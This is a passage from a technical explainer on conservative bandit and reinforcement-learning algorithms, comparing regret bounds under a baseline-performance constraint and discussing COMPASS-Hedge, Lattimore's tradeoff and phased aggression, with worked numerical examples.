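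LCBCE needs enough baseline plays to cover its uncertainty as well as its real losses. If the total uncertainty is also about ξ√t, the shortfall formula contains 2ξ instead of ξ, which quadruples the number of baseline plays to 1,333. The increase is a constant factor, so not knowing Δ₀ doesn't change the order of the bound.

### Bounds for bandits and MDPs

Yang and colleagues get a bound for each setting by inserting the best known value of ξ. In the table below, F stands for Δ₀/(αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)), which is 13.3 in the example at α = 0.1. The first term in each bound is the regret of ordinary learning, and the second is the regret added by conservatism. T is the number of rounds or episodes, and the table omits constants and logarithms.

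| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandit, K arms | √(KT) + K · F | √(KT) + K · F | Yes |
| Linear bandit, d features | d√T + d² · F | d√T + d² · F | Yes |
| Tabular MDP, S states, A actions, H steps | √(H³SAT) + H³SA · F | √(H³SAT) + H³SA · F | Yes |
| Low-rank MDP, d features, H steps | √(d²H³T) + d²H³ · F | √(d³H⁴T) + d³H⁴ · F | No |

In an MDP, μ₀ and Δ₀ are totals over H steps. If both grow in proportion to H, F shrinks in proportion to 1/H, so the cost rises more slowly with episode length than the table suggests.

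For linear bandits, CLUCB with known baseline rewards already had this upper bound, so the new lower bound shows that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Yang and colleagues also count the less cautious algorithm by Garcelon and colleagues as optimal, but its published bound is larger by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/(αμ₀), which is 3 in the example.

For tabular MDPs, the upper bound improves on CUCB-VI's by a factor of SH², which is 1,200 for a grid with 12 states and ten-step episodes, like the one Garcelon and colleagues used to test CUCB-VI.

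All these bounds cover the worst case over the values of the other actions. Yang and colleagues leave open whether their reduction can also give bounds that depend on the gaps of individual arms, like the bound Du and colleagues proved for GenCB.

### Low-rank MDPs

Estimating every state-action pair separately is impractical when there are millions of states. In a low-rank MDP, each pair has a known vector of d features, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. Suppose there are three typical situations, each with its own expected reward and next-state probabilities. A pair with features (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an expected reward equal to 0.5 times that of the first situation, plus 0.3 times that of the second and 0.2 times that of the third. Its next-state probabilities are mixed with the same weights.

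The expected future reward under any policy is therefore also linear in the features. The learner estimates only d weights per step, so the number of states can be infinite. With one step per episode, the problem is a linear bandit. For a million states, ten actions, ten steps and ten features, the factor in front of F is 10¹⁰ in the tabular bound and 10⁷ in the low-rank bound.

The upper bound for low-rank MDPs is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(dH) in the first term and dH in the second. The gap comes from LSVI-UCB, the unconstrained algorithm that Yang and colleagues use, rather than from the constraint. The lower bound is also less certain than the others, because Yang and colleagues extrapolate the unconstrained lower bound from linear bandits and tabular MDPs.

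*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) later proved a regret bound for unconstrained learning of

d√(H³T) + d⁷H⁸

whose first term matches the lower bound. This doesn't close the gap for conservative learning. The shortfall peaks early in the run, when an additive term counts in full, so the learner has to save d⁷H⁸ on top of the rest. With ten features, ten steps, αμ₀ = 0.5 and Δ₀ = 1, this alone adds about 2 × 10¹⁵ to the regret bound, whereas the entire cost of conservatism with LSVI-UCB is about 1.3 × 10⁷. An algorithm can thus have a better bound for long unconstrained runs and a much worse one under the constraint.

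The tabular row has the same weakness because it relies on a regret bound without an additive term. StepMix's bound, for example, includes an additive term of H³S²A. A term of that size would increase the regret due to the constraint by H³S²A · Δ₀/(αμ₀).

### A floor that permits growing losses

Conservatism adds only modest regret over long runs, partly because the constraint allows a loss in every round. In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) object that such a constraint lets regret relative to the optimal policy grow in proportion to αT.

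The constraint permits losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the ten-arm example at α = 0.1, a learner could earn 0.45 in every round and still satisfy the constraint. It would fall behind the baseline by 500 after 10,000 rounds and by 50,000 after a million. Relative to the best arm, it would lose three times as much. A learner that played only the baseline would also satisfy the constraint, and it would lose 0.1 per round relative to the best arm.

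But the algorithms in the table also have regret bounds, which rule out both kinds of behaviour. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a conservative learner loses at most 316 + 33 = 349 relative to the best arm over 10,000 rounds. Playing the baseline throughout would lose 1,000, so the learner finishes at least 651 ahead of the baseline. It may fall behind the baseline as it explores, but by no more than ξ²/(4Δ₀) = 25, the largest shortfall from the reduction with α set to zero. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the run.

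The limit of 25 rises as the gap shrinks. If the baseline is the best arm, exploration can't improve on it, and the learner can fall behind by ξ√T. That is 316 over 10,000 rounds and 3,162 over a million, still far below the 50,000 allowed in the longer run. The objection is therefore partly right, since over a long run the floor is looser than a good algorithm needs. But the floor is strict at the start, allowing a loss of only 5 after 100 rounds, when ordinary learning may already have lost 32.

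### Constant loss when the learner sees every reward

Hu and colleagues want a stricter standard, under which the loss relative to the baseline hardly grows. Their algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, relies on full information, meaning the learner sees the rewards of all actions after each round, including those it didn't choose. An investor is in this position because every share's return is public. The learner can then evaluate the alternatives while it plays the baseline, so it loses no reward by exploring.

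Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008), in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, studied how to achieve low regret relative to both the best action and a fixed mixture of actions. COMPASS-Hedge builds on their phased aggression approach. It mixes the baseline with Hedge, an algorithm that gradually shifts weight towards the actions that have done best so far.

Suppose Hedge's regret never exceeds R = 100. The learner begins by giving Hedge a share of 1/R, or 1%, so the learner can lose at most 1 relative to the baseline. It keeps this share until the baseline is more than 2R = 200 behind the best action. Hedge is at most 100 behind the best action, so by then it is at least 100 ahead of the baseline, and the 1% share has gained at least 1.

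The learner then restarts Hedge with a share of 2%. It can now lose at most 2, of which the earlier gain covers 1. In the next phase, the share is 4%, the possible loss is 4 and the earlier gains are at least 3. The net loss therefore never exceeds 1, whatever the rewards are. If the baseline is poor, Hedge's share reaches 100% after seven doublings. Each phase adds a few hundred to the regret relative to the best action, so the total is only a logarithmic factor larger than Hedge's own regret.

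This method requires R in advance. Against an adversary, R is about √T, but it can be much smaller when rewards are random and one action is clearly best. COMPASS-Hedge starts with an estimate of 2 for R. Whenever Hedge's observed regret exceeds the estimate, the algorithm at least doubles the estimate and resets Hedge's share to a small value. The loss relative to the baseline is then at most of order log²T. Hu and colleagues describe this loss as O(1) in their abstract, but their theorem doesn't give a constant bound.

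Regret relative to the best action is also of order log²T if the rewards are random and one action is clearly best. Against an adversary, regret stays near √T, provided the adversary doesn't react too strongly to the learner's past choices. Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the daily returns of S&P 500 shares from 2015 to 2024. The algorithm stayed close to a fund that tracks the whole market, while ordinary Hedge fell substantially behind.

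### The limit under bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, the learner has to risk losses to find out whether an alternative is better. The argument behind Wu and colleagues' lower bound implies that a learner that may lose only 10 units of reward in total can't reliably detect an advantage much smaller than 0.1 per round. If it misses an advantage of 0.05, it forgoes 500 units over 10,000 rounds and 50,000 over a million.

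By Lattimore's theorem, a learner whose worst-case regret relative to the baseline is B must have worst-case regret of order KT/B or more relative to some other arm. With K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, both regrets can be about 316. Lowering B to 100 raises the other regret to 1,000, and lowering B to 10 raises it to 10,000, the most the learner could lose in the entire run. If B stays constant as T grows, regret relative to some arm must grow in proportion to T. Knowing the baseline's reward doesn't help, because the proof keeps that reward at 1/2 in all the problems it compares.

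The conservative constraint avoids this conflict because the tolerated loss grows with time. In the example, αμ₀T exceeds √(KT) after 4,000 rounds, and from then on the tolerated loss is large enough for ordinary learning. The growth that Hu and colleagues object to is thus partly a consequence of bandit feedback. The allowance cannot stay constant in the long run, though growth like √T would be enough.

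Baselines that explore by themselves are an exception, as with DUET. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, adapt phased aggression to bandit feedback by importance weighting. They assume that the baseline plays every action with probability at least κ. As long as the baseline keeps part of the weight, no action becomes so rare that its importance weights grow too large. The expected loss relative to the baseline is then at most 1, and the worst-case regret is of order √T/κ, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that this regret must be at least of order √(T/κ) for some baselines.

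The assumption suits some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 neither wins nor loses on average. With this strategy as the baseline and κ = 1/3, Müller and colleagues' algorithm has an expected loss of at most 1 over the whole match, but can still win an amount proportional to T from an opponent who plays a fixed, predictable strategy.

The condition suits Zonlex less well. The company could meet it by showing each of nine new pages to 1% of its visitors, but the guarantee would then be relative to this mixture, not the current page. If the new pages get 0.25 clicks per visitor instead of 0.50, the mixture gets 0.0225 fewer clicks per visitor than the current page. Over a million visitors, the company would lose 22,500 clicks even if the algorithm never departed from this baseline.
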